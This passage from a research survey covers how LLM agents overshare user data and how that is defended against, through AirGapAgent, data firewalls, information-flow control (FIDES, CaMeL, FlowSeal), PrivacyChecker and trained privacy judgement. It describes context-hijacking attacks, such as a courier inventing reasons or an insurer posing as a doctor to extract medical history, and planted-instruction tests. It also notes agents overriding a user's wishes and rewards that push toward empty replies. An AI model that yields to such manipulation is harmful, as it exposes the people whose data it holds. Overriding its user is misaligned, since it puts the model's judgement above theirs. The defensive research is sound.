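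The usual reply is that using part of Nissenbaum's framework still helps. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu partly agree. They write that the shortcomings do not make existing work obsolete and that parts of the framework can be useful by themselves, provided researchers do not claim to have measured privacy in Nissenbaum's full sense. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, offers evidence that partial use helps. He trained models on about 700 synthetic examples that listed which facts they could and could not share for a task. The models disclosed less while remaining useful, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, which uses human-annotated examples.

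Lists of allowed and disallowed facts are a crude version of the theory, but they changed what the models disclosed in situations outside their training. The critics faulted the PrivacyLens benchmark, however, so the result shows progress only by its standard, which reflects general norms in the United States. A hospital in another country would still have to find out what its own patients expect.

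## Limiting what the agent can see and send

Agents disclose too much even when nobody is trying to trick them, and telling them to be careful only partly helps. Developers can instead restrict what the agent can access, since it can't reveal a fact it never received, however persuasive the other party is. If the agent needs sensitive data, ordinary program code can check each outgoing message and block it if it would go to the wrong person.

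### AirGapAgent

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) addresses an attack it calls context hijacking, in which a third party invents circumstances that make a disclosure seem appropriate. In one example, an agent is booking a restaurant table when the other party claims that aliens are invading and asks for the user's age to help save the Earth. More plausible stories are hard to rule out in advance because most facts are appropriate to share in some setting. For example, an agent that gives medical details to doctors would also give them to anyone who convinced it that they were a doctor.

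Their design splits the work between two language models. The selector receives the task, a general privacy instruction and all the user's data, and picks out the facts the task needs. It never receives a message from the third party. The conversation model talks to the third party but has only the selected facts. If *q* is the third party's question, *t* the task and *U* the user's data, the two designs differ as follows:

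Ordinary agent: *A*(*q*, *t*, *U*)

AirGapAgent: *A*(*q*, *t*, *M*(*t*, *U*))

*A* is the conversation model and *M* is the selector. Because the question *q* is not an input to *M*, no question can change which facts the selector picks. A false story may still get the conversation model to reveal facts, but only those the selector passed on.

The researchers tested this on invented user profiles and tasks such as booking a table or arranging a doctor's appointment. Each test was one multiple-choice question about one fact. The table gives the protection rate, which is the share of questions about protected facts where the agent did not disclose the fact. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

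| Model | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, attack | AirGapAgent, no attack | AirGapAgent, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 97.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 97.0% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 95.7% | 90.9% |

AirGapAgent's rates still fell under attack because the selector, which the attacker cannot influence, sometimes passes on facts the task does not need. The conversation model usually withholds these facts when there is no attack, but a false story can lead it to reveal them.

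The extra protection made the agent less useful. With Gemini Ultra and no attack, completeness fell from 98.9% to 88.7%, so the agent left out about one in nine needed facts. Gemini Ultra had also labeled which facts each task needed, and this probably raised its scores.

### When the selector makes mistakes

On a harder set of 26 facts and eight tasks, the selector withheld 90% of the facts it should have. It always withheld social security numbers, medications and religious beliefs when the task did not call for them, but withheld the user's age only 50% of the time and weekly exercise hours only 40%. AgentCIScope found a similar pattern in agents themselves.

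Some of these errors may be in the labels. One label allowed an agent to tell a recruiter about the user's holiday preferences, on the grounds that an employer needs certainty when scheduling shifts. A shared fact can also reveal one that the selector withheld, as when an email address contains the user's name.

The selector also needs a clear description of the task. When the researchers replaced each description with only its general domain, such as "recommendations", the share of protected facts withheld fell from 90% to 57% on average. For film recommendations, it fell from 94% to 35%. People often give assistants brief instructions, so a product built this way might have to ask what the user wants before selecting anything.

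### Replacing exact data with coarser data

AirGapAgent's selector passes on each fact in full or not at all, which works badly for facts that are both needed and sensitive. For example, the cancer patient might ask her agent to arrange a furniture delivery for Tuesday, when her calendar lists "oncology appointment at 3 pm".

| What the agent receives | Can it avoid a clash? | What a persuasive courier could learn |
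|---|---|---|
| "Oncology appointment at 3 pm" | Yes | That she may have cancer |
| Nothing | No | Nothing about the appointment |
| "Busy from 3 to 4" | Yes | That she is unavailable for that hour |

The less detailed entry is enough to arrange the delivery. If the courier asks why 3 pm is impossible, the agent cannot disclose the reason because the entry does not include it.

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that coarsens data in this way. In its travel-planning example, the system changes medical checkups on 10 and 12 June to "Not available June 10 and 12" and a street address to "Paris area", and it blocks a passport number entirely.

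The rules come from simulated conversations between a user's assistant and another company's agent. In some, the assistant shared only what was appropriate, and in others, the company's agent tried to extract more. Claude Sonnet 4 compared the two kinds of conversation and wrote rules for which information to share, make less specific or block. Each domain has its own rules, so an allergy passes through when the assistant is planning a trip but not when it is looking for a house. Another model applies the rules to each record the assistant retrieves. This model receives neither the assistant's query nor the other agent's messages, so an attacker cannot send it messages.

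Coarsening can remove details the agent needs. "Busy from 3 to 4" leaves out the hospital's location, so the agent might accept a delivery at 4:05 while the patient is still travelling home. A better rule would extend the busy period to cover the journey. Coarsening can also leave in enough detail to reveal private information. If she is busy at 3 pm every third Tuesday for six months, someone with access to the whole calendar might guess that she is having regular treatment. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their system, which coarsens each fact separately even though a region, a family structure and a rare allergy could together identify someone.

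Rules learned from conversations are based on what assistants did, not on what users would have wanted on reflection. The researchers recommend that people review the rules and correct them over time.

### Limiting what the other party can say

The same system restricts incoming messages. A language model converts each one into a form with a fixed set of fields, such as dates, price and room type. A program then deletes any field outside that set and any value of the wrong type. It also replaces free text such as hotel names with labels like "hotel_1", and restores the names in the assistant's replies.

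In one example, a travel agent offers two hotels and then asks where the user works, because many companies have corporate rates. Converting the message into a form keeps the prices but drops the question, because the form has no field for an employer. The assistant therefore never has to decide whether to answer.

In the travel tests with GPT-5, 88.5% of attempts to extract private information succeeded without protection. Coarsening alone reduced this to 29.3%, restricting messages alone to 20.7%, and both together to 7.8%. The assistant still covered about 96% of the required parts of each plan. Claude Sonnet 4 remained more exposed, with an average of 16.8% of attacks succeeding across travel, property and insurance.

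A fixed form works better for hotel bookings than for a conversation with a friend, where few topics fit a list of fields. It also doesn't stop false values, such as an invented price, and may make them harder to notice because it removes the pushy language around them.

### Facts that are both needed and sensitive

Abdelnabi and colleagues also built their own version of AirGapAgent and tested it with GPT-5 on travel planning. Unlike the original tests, these used full conversations in which the attacker could try again. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

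| Information the attacker wanted | AirGapAgent version | Both firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the trip | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| Related but private | 66.7% | 4.2% |
| Related and useful | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| All privacy attacks | 67.3% | 5.5% |

They conclude that passing or blocking whole facts cannot protect information the task needs. That explains the third row but not the first, since a working selector should have blocked facts unrelated to the trip. The selector may have passed on too much because their task description was broad, covering activities, restaurants, preferences and insurance. The original design also did badly with vague descriptions.

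The comparison also favours the firewalls in two ways. It used the same two invented users whose conversations had produced the rules, although GPT-5's result for two other users was only slightly worse, at 9.1%. It also compared a selector with a system that restricts incoming messages as well. Comparing the selector with coarsening alone is fairer, and coarsening's 29.3% is still less than half of 67.3%.

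Even with both firewalls, nearly a quarter of attacks on useful facts succeeded. Most of the remaining failures came from rules that allowed too much detail, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. In other cases, a rule allowed a general field such as recent insurance claims, but the record contained specific items and amounts.

### Labels that travel with data

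Selecting and coarsening both rely on a language model to judge what a task needs. Information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, moves the final check into ordinary code. Each piece of data carries a label that lists who may read it. Before the agent sends anything, a program compares the data's label with the list of recipients.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied this to agents in a Microsoft system named FIDES. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then anything the agent produces from both *x* and *y* has the readers

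*R*(*xy*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

The program allows a message only if every recipient is in this set.

Suppose a patient, her doctor and her insurer may read her X-ray report, but only she and her doctor may read a letter from her cancer clinic. The agent reads both and drafts an email to the insurer about her broken wrist. Only people allowed to read both documents may read the draft, so the program blocks the email. The program does not interpret the conversation, so nothing the insurer says can change this.

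The program would block the draft even if the draft said nothing about cancer. It cannot detect which parts of the input a language model used, so it gives each output the combined label of everything the model has read. As an agent reads more, fewer people can receive its messages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless.

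FIDES handles this by hiding data from the main model. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation so far, the program stores it as a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also send a question about it to a separate model that has no tools, and the program can limit the answer to a fixed format such as yes or no. For example, the main model could check whether the patient is free at 3 pm without reading her calendar.

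FIDES can allow short answers, such as "yes" or "no", to be used where the original data could not be, because they carry little information. This works well against instructions planted in an email, because a single "yes" cannot contain them. It protects privacy less well, because a one-word answer can still reveal something sensitive, such as whether someone has cancer.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL, another 2025 system. CaMeL records each value's sources and permitted readers, and Python functions check this record before each tool call. *Flowsh* (2026) adds reader labels to a command shell, which agents use to run programs and handle files.

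### What the check guarantees

If the labels are right and every route out of the system passes through the check, restricted data cannot go directly to anyone outside its list of readers, even if an attacker fully controls what the model writes. No prompt or training method can guarantee this.

The guarantee covers only direct transfers. An outsider who can see which actions an agent takes may learn something from the choice, just as a refusal to answer can reveal a diagnosis. Costa and colleagues explain that preventing this would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent had read something confidential. Their model also does not cover clues such as message timing.

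The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. By their own count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. This is strong evidence that FIDES stops planted instructions, but it does not show how much ordinary oversharing the labels would prevent. In these tests, FIDES hid only untrusted data, not confidential data.

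The checks also stopped legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The average across the four settings fell from about 84% without checks to 50% with FIDES, though Costa and colleagues call the loss of usefulness modest. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel result from 41% to 68%, mainly because it was better at working with variables it could not read. Current models are far more capable than either, so the loss today is probably smaller.

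*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about privacy. Its system, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share something, whether or not the agent has noticed a privacy question. Across eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of protected items. It scored 72.4% for usefulness on harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence.

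FlowSeal still uses a language model for one step, judging whether a draft reveals a protected record in different words. That model receives only the records and the draft, so the attacker cannot message it directly. It could miss a subtle paraphrase. The researchers also excluded planted instructions from their tests.

### Who writes the labels

This kind of check depends on accurate labels. Most personal data has none, so developers have to derive them. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. This is a sensible default, but the people who received an email aren't always the same people who should have the information. If a colleague emails the whole team about someone's illness, an agent may repeat the news to anyone on the team. A patient's agent, meanwhile, couldn't forward a doctor's letter to a specialist if the doctor had sent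 it only to the patient.

FlowSeal labels records by their source instead of asking the agent what looks sensitive. This stops an attacker from influencing the label, but the owner still has to decide who else may receive the record.

More detailed rules can handle more situations, but they also leave more room for mistakes. *SPA* (2026) notes that when developers write a separate policy for each tool, the guarantee depends on every policy being correct and complete. An agent may also use tools that nobody has labelled. *APPA* (2026) allows developers to add labels gradually, but the system still needs a default for unlabelled tools, which blocks useful work if it is strict and lets data through if it is lenient.

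Whether the check would have protected Matt Robb's address depends on how the list of readers was set. A list can name individual people, so it can distinguish one buyer from another, which a rule about buyers in general cannot do. If Robb had been the only reader at first, and each sale he approved had added that buyer, the check would have stopped Muse's message to the stranger. But if the software had treated his "always allow" setting as permission for every buyer, the stranger would have been on the list and the check would have let the message through.

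### Tasks that change midway

Access limits are easiest to set when it is clear from the start what information a task requires, but often it isn't. For example, a patient may ask her agent to book a doctor's appointment without mentioning exercise or diet, and the office may then ask about both before the appointment.

AirGapAgent asks the user, who can approve one extra fact. This keeps the decision with someone the attacker does not control, but attackers can deceive people too. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for approval lead to fatigue, and a tired user may choose "always allow". Bagdasarian and colleagues describe the approval step but do not report how well it works.

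FIDES has difficulty when the agent must read data before it knows what to do next, which was true of only 5% of the office tasks but about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. Some of these cases are simple. If a user asks the agent to schedule a meeting if an email requests one, the agent needs only a yes or no from the separate model. A request to read a file and follow its instructions is harder, and FIDES deliberately blocks many banking tasks of this kind because it cannot distinguish a real bill from a planted one.

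Conversations with other agents are harder still. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that systems such as CaMeL and FIDES assume the user's request largely determines the agent's actions, whereas in a negotiation the agent's next step depends on what the other side says.

Users also make legitimate exceptions. The patient might tell her agent to send her diagnosis to the insurer for a new claim, although the label forbids it. *Flowsh* describes a looser rule that allows data to leave if its recipients are permitted readers or if no untrusted text has influenced the decision. The agent could then follow her instruction but not one hidden in an email. However, this rule is safe only if an agent acting without outside influence does what its user wants, and agents in benchmarks such as CIMemories overshared with no attacker present. A safer exception would name the fact and the recipient, and expire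 when the task ends.

### Why content-safety filters have no close equivalent

Access limits work because an agent's private data is stored in separate records. A program can withhold a clinic's letter from the model during one task and supply it during the next, and the model works equally well without it.

Knowledge of how to make a weapon, by contrast, is learned in training and spread across the same weights that hold ordinary chemistry. No program can remove it for one conversation and restore it for the next. Developers can leave dangerous documents out of the training data or try to remove what a model learned from them, but this changes the model for everyone, including chemists with good reasons to ask. A capable model may also infer some of the missing information from general knowledge. Filters therefore have to check requests and answers while the model still has the knowledge.

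This contrast has exceptions. If an agent has to look up a dangerous procedure in a laboratory's database, the laboratory can restrict access to that record just as a clinic would. Some personal information is also in the model's weights. The models that Wen and Li tested could name some interview subjects from training alone, and withholding the user's files would not have prevented that.

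## Judging each disclosure against its context

Limits on access work less well when an agent has to answer an email using documents that mix facts the recipient needs with facts the recipient shouldn't get. Developers can then have a language model judge each disclosure just before it happens, using the parameters of contextual integrity. How well this works depends on the model's standard for what is appropriate and on whether its information about the recipient is true.

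### Information-flow cards

*Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes an early version, an assistant that fills in web forms. One language model, the supervisor, writes a short structured description of the data transfer, called an information-flow card, and then decides whether the form needs that piece of data. Another, the filler, enters the data but receives only the fields the supervisor has approved.

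Suppose the cancer patient asks her assistant to fill in an application for a software engineering job, and the form has a field for "Drug prescriptions". A card based on the team's prompts might read as follows.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sender | The applicant, through her assistant |
| Recipient | The employer's hiring team |
| Subject | The applicant |
| Type of information | Current medication |
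| Context and goal | Applying for a job, so that the employer can assess her skills |
| Common norm | Employers judge applicants on their qualifications, not their health |
| Is the data necessary? | No |

The field stays blank, and the supervisor starts a new card for the next field. If the supervisor answers "unsure", the assistant asks the user. For "Academic degree", the answer would be yes. On a form for an annual check-up, the card for the same prescriptions would name a doctor's office as the recipient, so the answer should change to yes.

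The prompts omit the transmission principle, one of Nissenbaum's five parameters. The omission makes little difference for a job application, but the principle was decisive for Matt Robb, who wanted buyers to have his address only after he had agreed to the sale.

To test the assistant, eight people rated which of 51 kinds of data were necessary for each of 14 kinds of form. The table compares three designs. Leakage is the share of fields the assistant filled in when it should have left them blank, and completeness is the share of necessary fields it filled in correctly.

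| Design | Gemini Ultra: leakage / completeness | Gemini Pro: leakage / completeness | Mistral Small: leakage / completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model that censors itself | 21% / 79% | 46% / 71% | 77% / 72% |
| Supervisor without a card | 3% / 82% | 1% / 66% | 38% / 84% |
| Supervisor with a card | 1% / 86% | 4% / 72% | 6% / 81% |

With the Gemini models, separating the supervisor from the filler provided most of the protection, and the card mainly helped the assistant fill in more of the required information on the form. The card greatly reduced leakage only for Mistral Small.

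The supervisor in these tests received the form and the name of the field, but not the user's data. When Ghalebikesabi and colleagues added the data to Gemini Pro's prompt, leakage rose from 1% to 17% without a card and from 4% to 10% with one. A supervisor of this kind seems to work better when it is given only the type of fact it is judging, not the fact itself.

Withholding too much was a persistent problem. The assistant with cards filled in only about a quarter of the health details that forms needed. The raters disagreed so often that about a quarter of the form and data combinations were labelled "unsure". One rater thought a credit card application in the United States did not need a social security number, which is technically correct because non-citizens can use other identification. When the team rewrote the prompt to match this rater's cautious preferences, leakage by that rater's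 standard fell from 17% to 1%, but completeness fell from 83% to 51%.

Another drawback of the design is the number of calls it makes to the supervisor. The assistant handles each field separately, so a form with seven fields takes seven calls before the filler enters anything.

### PrivacyChecker

As ConfAIde showed, a model can recognise that a fact is private and still reveal it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, tested GPT-4o on PrivacyLens, the benchmark in which a model completes the last step of an agent's task. When they asked directly, GPT-4o judged the sensitive information correctly in 98% of cases. When it had to write the message, it leaked some of that information in 33% of cases, even though they had asked for "the highest level of discretion" in the prompt. Its written reasoning focused on finishing the task and rarely mentioned privacy.

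PrivacyChecker is a prompt that makes the model apply its judgement during the task:

1. The model lists every flow of information that the task might involve, with the sender, recipient, subject, type of information and transmission principle of each.
2. For each flow, it decides whether the task needs the information and, if so, whether the agent may share it with this recipient on the user's behalf.
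3. It writes the message, leaving out each fact it has ruled against or replacing it with a general summary. Developers can add a written privacy guideline here.

In an example from the prompt, a user asks the agent to reply to a colleague, Maria, about a quarterly report and his medical appointment. The model lists three flows, allowing the sales figures and the time of a review meeting but rejecting details of the appointment, so the agent might tell Maria only that he will be away. This is tactful, but the example also teaches the model to overrule the user, who asked the agent to write about the appointment and may have had good reason to tell Maria.

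The table shows results on 493 PrivacyLens cases. Leakage is the share of cases in which the message disclosed something sensitive, and another model rated helpfulness from 0 to 3. The "before" figures come from runs that already used the prompt asking for discretion.

| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8% | 24.2% | 2.68 | 2.65 |
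| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 43.2% | 22.4% | 2.66 | 2.48 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.5% | 15.9% | 2.65 | 2.49 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 36.1% | 11.8% | 2.62 | 2.40 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 2.69 | 2.45 |
| GPT-4.5 | 29.4% | 9.6% | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% | 2.69 | 2.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 2.58 | 2.35 |

Wang and colleagues say that PrivacyChecker reduces leakage by over 75% across diverse models. Leakage fell by that much for DeepSeek-R1 and very nearly that much for GPT-4o, but by only 39% to 68% for the other six models. Helpfulness fell for all eight, and it fell most for the two models with the largest reductions in leakage. GPT-4.5, however, leaked two thirds less with very little loss of helpfulness.

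The team read all 36 of DeepSeek-R1's remaining failures. In 18, the model had listed the sensitive flow but wrongly judged it acceptable. In 11, it had judged correctly but disclosed the fact anyway. It had missed the flow in three, and the last four were mistakes by the model that scored the messages. PrivacyChecker's prompt requires a model to apply norms but doesn't specify them, so the 18 misjudgments came from the model's own idea of what is acceptable.

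Writing the judgements down greatly reduced leakage in weaker models. When Qwen3-14B had to judge without stating its verdicts, leakage nearly doubled, to 30.6%. In another test, the researchers supplied the sensitive flow themselves, and GPT-4o's leakage fell to 4.3%, which they take as evidence that better extraction would help. However, the prompt for that test also told the model not to share the information, so the model no longer had to identify the sensitive flow or judge it. GPT-4o still leaked in some cases after receiving the correct answer, which is a good reason to check the finished message too.

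Wang and colleagues also ran a supervisor based on Ghalebikesabi's cards on the same cases. With GPT-4o, the supervisor leaked in 14.4% of cases, compared with 8.3% for PrivacyChecker, but the supervisor's messages were slightly more helpful.

### Tests with live tools and other agents

Wang and colleagues rebuilt 150 of the PrivacyLens cases so that an agent running OpenAI's o3 had to search for the information itself in real Gmail and Notion accounts. The agent connected to these accounts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give models tools. In another version, the recipient also had an agent, and the two agents wrote to each other.

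PrivacyChecker has been added to an agent in three ways: as part of the agent's general instructions, as part of the description of the email tool, and as a separate tool that reviews a draft before the agent sends it.

| Setting | No checker | In the general instructions | In the email tool | As a separate tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live tools | 26.3% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| Live tools and two agents | 24.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 8.7% |

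On the original recorded cases, o3 leaked in 17.4% without the checker. The team attributes much of the increase with live agents to clutter from failed and repeated searches. In one case, an agent found a confidential strategy document but missed the public presentation it should have used. The three placements differ by only a handful of cases, so developers can reasonably choose by how many extra model calls each one needs. The general instructions need none. A separate tool needs at least one for each message and another after each revision, but it leaves a record that an auditor can read.

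PrivacyChecker was less protective on 36 new cases in which the agent used three tools, reducing leakage from 28.6% to 16.7% in the version with two agents. The sample is small, but most errors were sensitive flows that the model had missed or described vaguely, and such errors become more likely as an agent reads more.

### Training a model to judge for itself

Developers can also train the agent's model to make this judgement. Lan first prompted the model to classify each personal detail, before answering, as necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate to share. He then used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores several of the model's answers to the same task and training makes the better ones more likely. The combined method is called contextual integrity reinforcement learning (CI-RL).

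GPT-4 wrote all 729 examples: 590 for training, 66 for choosing the best version of the model and 73 for the final test. They are emails and chat messages from ten areas of life, including healthcare, finance, work and friendship. Each follows one of three transmission principles. Confidentiality means that only a suitable recipient gets the information. Proportionality means that the sender shares no more than the task requires. Consent means that the sender shares details about people only if they have agreed to it.

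In one example, a student named Emily Johnson wants to ask a tutoring centre for help. GPT-4 listed three keywords that her email should contain ("Emily", "MATH201" and "integrals") and three that it should not ("123 Maple", from her address; "uncle", from a note about his health; and "C-", her last exam grade). The reward for an email is

*R* = *a*/*A* − *d*/*D*,

where *A* and *D* are the numbers of required and restricted keywords, and *a* and *d* are how many of each appear in the email. If the answer does not follow the required format, *R* is −1. An email with everything the centre needs and nothing else scores 1. An email with all six keywords scores 0, the same as an empty one.

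This method is easy to run and audit, but it measures wording rather than the information disclosed. An email that mentions a sick relative and a nearly failed exam would score 1 even though it reveals two of the three restricted facts. The labels also reflect GPT-4's idea of the norms, which is open to dispute, since a tutor might well want to know Emily's grade.

The training still carried over to harder tests. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports these results on PrivacyLens, which involves tools and has much longer inputs than the training examples.

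| Model | Leakage: original / reasoning prompt / CI-RL | Helpfulness: original / reasoning prompt / CI-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% / 28.8% / 31.1% | 1.78 / 1.17 / 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% / 44.8% / 33.7% | 1.99 / 2.13 / 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% / 21.3% / 18.5% | 1.05 / 1.29 / 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% / 42.8% / 33.9% | 2.37 / 2.27 / 2.30 |

CI-RL reduced leakage considerably more than the reasoning prompt did for the two Qwen models, although Microsoft describes it as reducing leakage nearly as much as the prompt. For Mistral, the prompt alone made the messages much less helpful, and CI-RL training restored their helpfulness. Llama's overall leakage did not fall, but the original model was so unhelpful that many of its messages were unlikely to leak anything. Among its helpful messages, leakage fell from 38.9% to 29.4%.

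Lan also tested the trained Qwen2.5-7B on ConfAIde's meeting summaries. The share that revealed the secret fell from 80% to 30%, while the share that left out the public information rose from 10% to 15%.

A trained model needs no separate judge, but its rules are harder to change. A hospital can edit a prompt on the day its policy changes, whereas CI-RL would need new keyword lists and another round of training.

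### Can useful content make up for a leak?

CI-RL's reward lets needed facts offset private ones. If Emily's email contains everything the centre needs and also her grade, it scores 0.67, exactly as much as an email that protects her privacy but leaves out one needed fact. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, argue that rewards of this kind teach models to accept small leaks in exchange for usefulness. Their reward depends on whether anything leaked at all:

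*R* = −min(*L*^*α* + *H*^*β* + *b*₁, 1) if *L* > 0,

*R* = *b*₂ + (1 − *b*₂)*H*^*β* if *L* = 0.

*L* is the share of protected facts that leaked, and *H* is helpfulness from 0 to 1. The exponent *α* is below 1, so even a small leak brings a large penalty, and *β* is above 1, so very helpful answers get a disproportionately larger reward. The constants *b*₁ and *b*₂ shift the penalty and the reward.

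The table applies both rewards to Emily's email. Helpfulness is the share of needed facts, and the parameters are *α* = 0.5, *β* = 2, *b*₁ = 0 and *b*₂ = 0.3. The exponents are only for illustration.

| Contents of the email | CI-RL | PrivAct |
|---|---|---|
| All three needed facts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two needed facts | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| All three needed facts and her grade | 0.67 | −1.00 |
| Her grade and nothing else | −0.33 | −0.58 |
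| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.30 |

PrivAct's reward scores any leak lower than sending nothing. Once something has leaked, a more useful email scores lower than a useless one, so the model cannot offset the penalty by being helpful. This suits clearly private facts but is harsh where the label is doubtful, as with Emily's grade, because a model would learn to send an empty email rather than risk including one arguable detail.

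The trained models remained helpful in tests. PrivAct uses three models in sequence to write, check and revise each reply. With Mistral-7B on PrivacyLens, 11.4% of replies leaked something, compared with 23.7% for a competing system that analyses privacy in separate steps, and helpfulness was almost the same (86.3% and 86.9%). The paper's headline reduction of "12.32%" is the difference between these leakage rates in percentage points. PrivAct's training data also came from PrivacyLens, so the result is weaker evidence of general skill than CI-RL's. On ConfAIde, Mistral's errors in free responses fell from 95.4% to between 80% and 84%, but the Qwen model's rose slightly.

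Cheng and colleagues also object that the written analysis in methods such as PrivacyChecker is itself a list of the user's secrets and can leak. CI-RL has the same weakness, because its reward counts only keywords in the final answer. PrivAct avoids the written analysis, but its reward also measures leaks only in the final reply, and the drafts its three models pass to one another may still contain private facts.

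### Learning from human judgements

CI-RL uses norms supplied by GPT-4, and PrivAct relies on a benchmark's lists of sensitive facts. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) instead collected 3,516 judgements from 599 people. For each judgement, a person read a situation and two possible messages from an agent, marked whether each message leaked something private or left out something important, chose the better message and explained why. The dataset has 1,350 message pairs, 200 of them for testing.

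Annotators agreed with each other about leaks in 78% of comparisons. They had less information for judging omissions, because they saw only the two messages and not the documents the agent had read. They saw a pair only if three language models all agreed that at least one message leaked, so the data may contain few disclosures that people object to but models do not.

During training, a language model reads what people wrote about the two original messages for a task, then compares new messages for that task in pairs. Very short messages lose points, to keep the trained model from avoiding leaks by writing almost nothing. Tamber and colleagues also trained the same models with CI-RL, using its original data. The table gives the share of test messages with each kind of error.

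| Model and training | Leaks something | Leaves out something needed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with CI-RL | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-8B with human judgements | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B with CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B with human judgements | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
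| GPT-5.5, no extra training | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

Both methods reduced leakage, but CI-RL did so partly by leaving out more of what the recipient needed. The comparison somewhat favours the method based on human judgements, because its training data came from the same source as the test cases. Tamber and colleagues write that their method brings a small model "within reach" of leading commercial ones. Nemotron's score of 32.6% is close to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's 35.4% but only about half of GPT-5.5's. A simple prompt asking for privacy raised GPT-5.5's score to 70.7% and lowered its leakage to 14.5%.

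The study also measured how much a verdict depends on which model is the judge. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Four commercial models had an average kappa of 0.47 with one another on leaks, which rose to 0.71 when they could read the human judgements. Some of that increase is unsurprising, since judges who read the same notes tend to agree. When the models could read only the notes on the other message in the pair, their agreement with the researchers' own careful labels improved less, from 0.45 to 0.54. A company that relies on one model as its privacy judge is therefore adopting standards that another model might not apply.

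### When the recipient lies

Suppose the insurance agent writes to the patient's AI agent, claims to be from the patient's doctor's office and asks for her medical history before an appointment. A card would list her doctor as the recipient and treatment as the purpose. Sharing would be correct if those entries were true, so a model that reasons better would still mistakenly share her history with the insurance agent.

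Neither card-based supervisors nor PrivacyChecker has been properly tested in this way. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues left malicious recipients to future work. They did test their supervisor against mild persuasion, because the model that worded the form fields was instructed to make each request seem necessary and harmless. But the supervisor took a form's purpose from its title and description, and a dishonest recipient would write both. In the live PrivacyChecker tests with two agents, the researchers gave each agent an accurate description of the people its owner knew. A real agent might have to work out from the message itself who is writing.

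Using a separate model as the judge does not solve this on its own. PrivacyChecker's separate tool receives the draft and a record of the agent's steps, which can include the emails it has read. A story that misleads the agent may also mislead the judge, especially if both run on the same model. The agent also consults the tool only because it is instructed to, so it could skip the check. Developers could prevent this by building the check into the function that sends email, so that no draft is sent unchecked.

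A safer design would take the recipient's identity from a source the recipient does not control, such as the user's contacts or a verified account. As in AirGapAgent, the judge could work without reading the recipient's messages. It would receive the draft, the recipient's verified identity and the user's description of the task. However, an honest recipient could no longer explain an unexpected request, so the agent would have to ask the user about it.

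Verifying a requester's identity does not establish their purpose, since a real doctor can ask for records out of curiosity. Some conditions also depend on what the recipient does later, such as confidentiality, which Bagdasarian and colleagues give as an example of a transmission principle. Confidentiality means that the recipient will not pass the information on, and no check at the moment of sending can confirm this.

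### Comparison with a written content policy

Content-safety filters can also apply a developer's own written rules, such as a pharmacy's policy on questions about doses. The conversation usually contains the information needed to apply such a rule. Users can lie to the filter too, for example by claiming to be a nurse, but the developer can choose to give everyone the same cautious answer and accept that some nurses will have to look elsewhere. A privacy guardrail has no equivalent fallback, because if it treats everyone who claims to be the patient's doctor as a possible impostor, her real doctor never gets the diagnosis.

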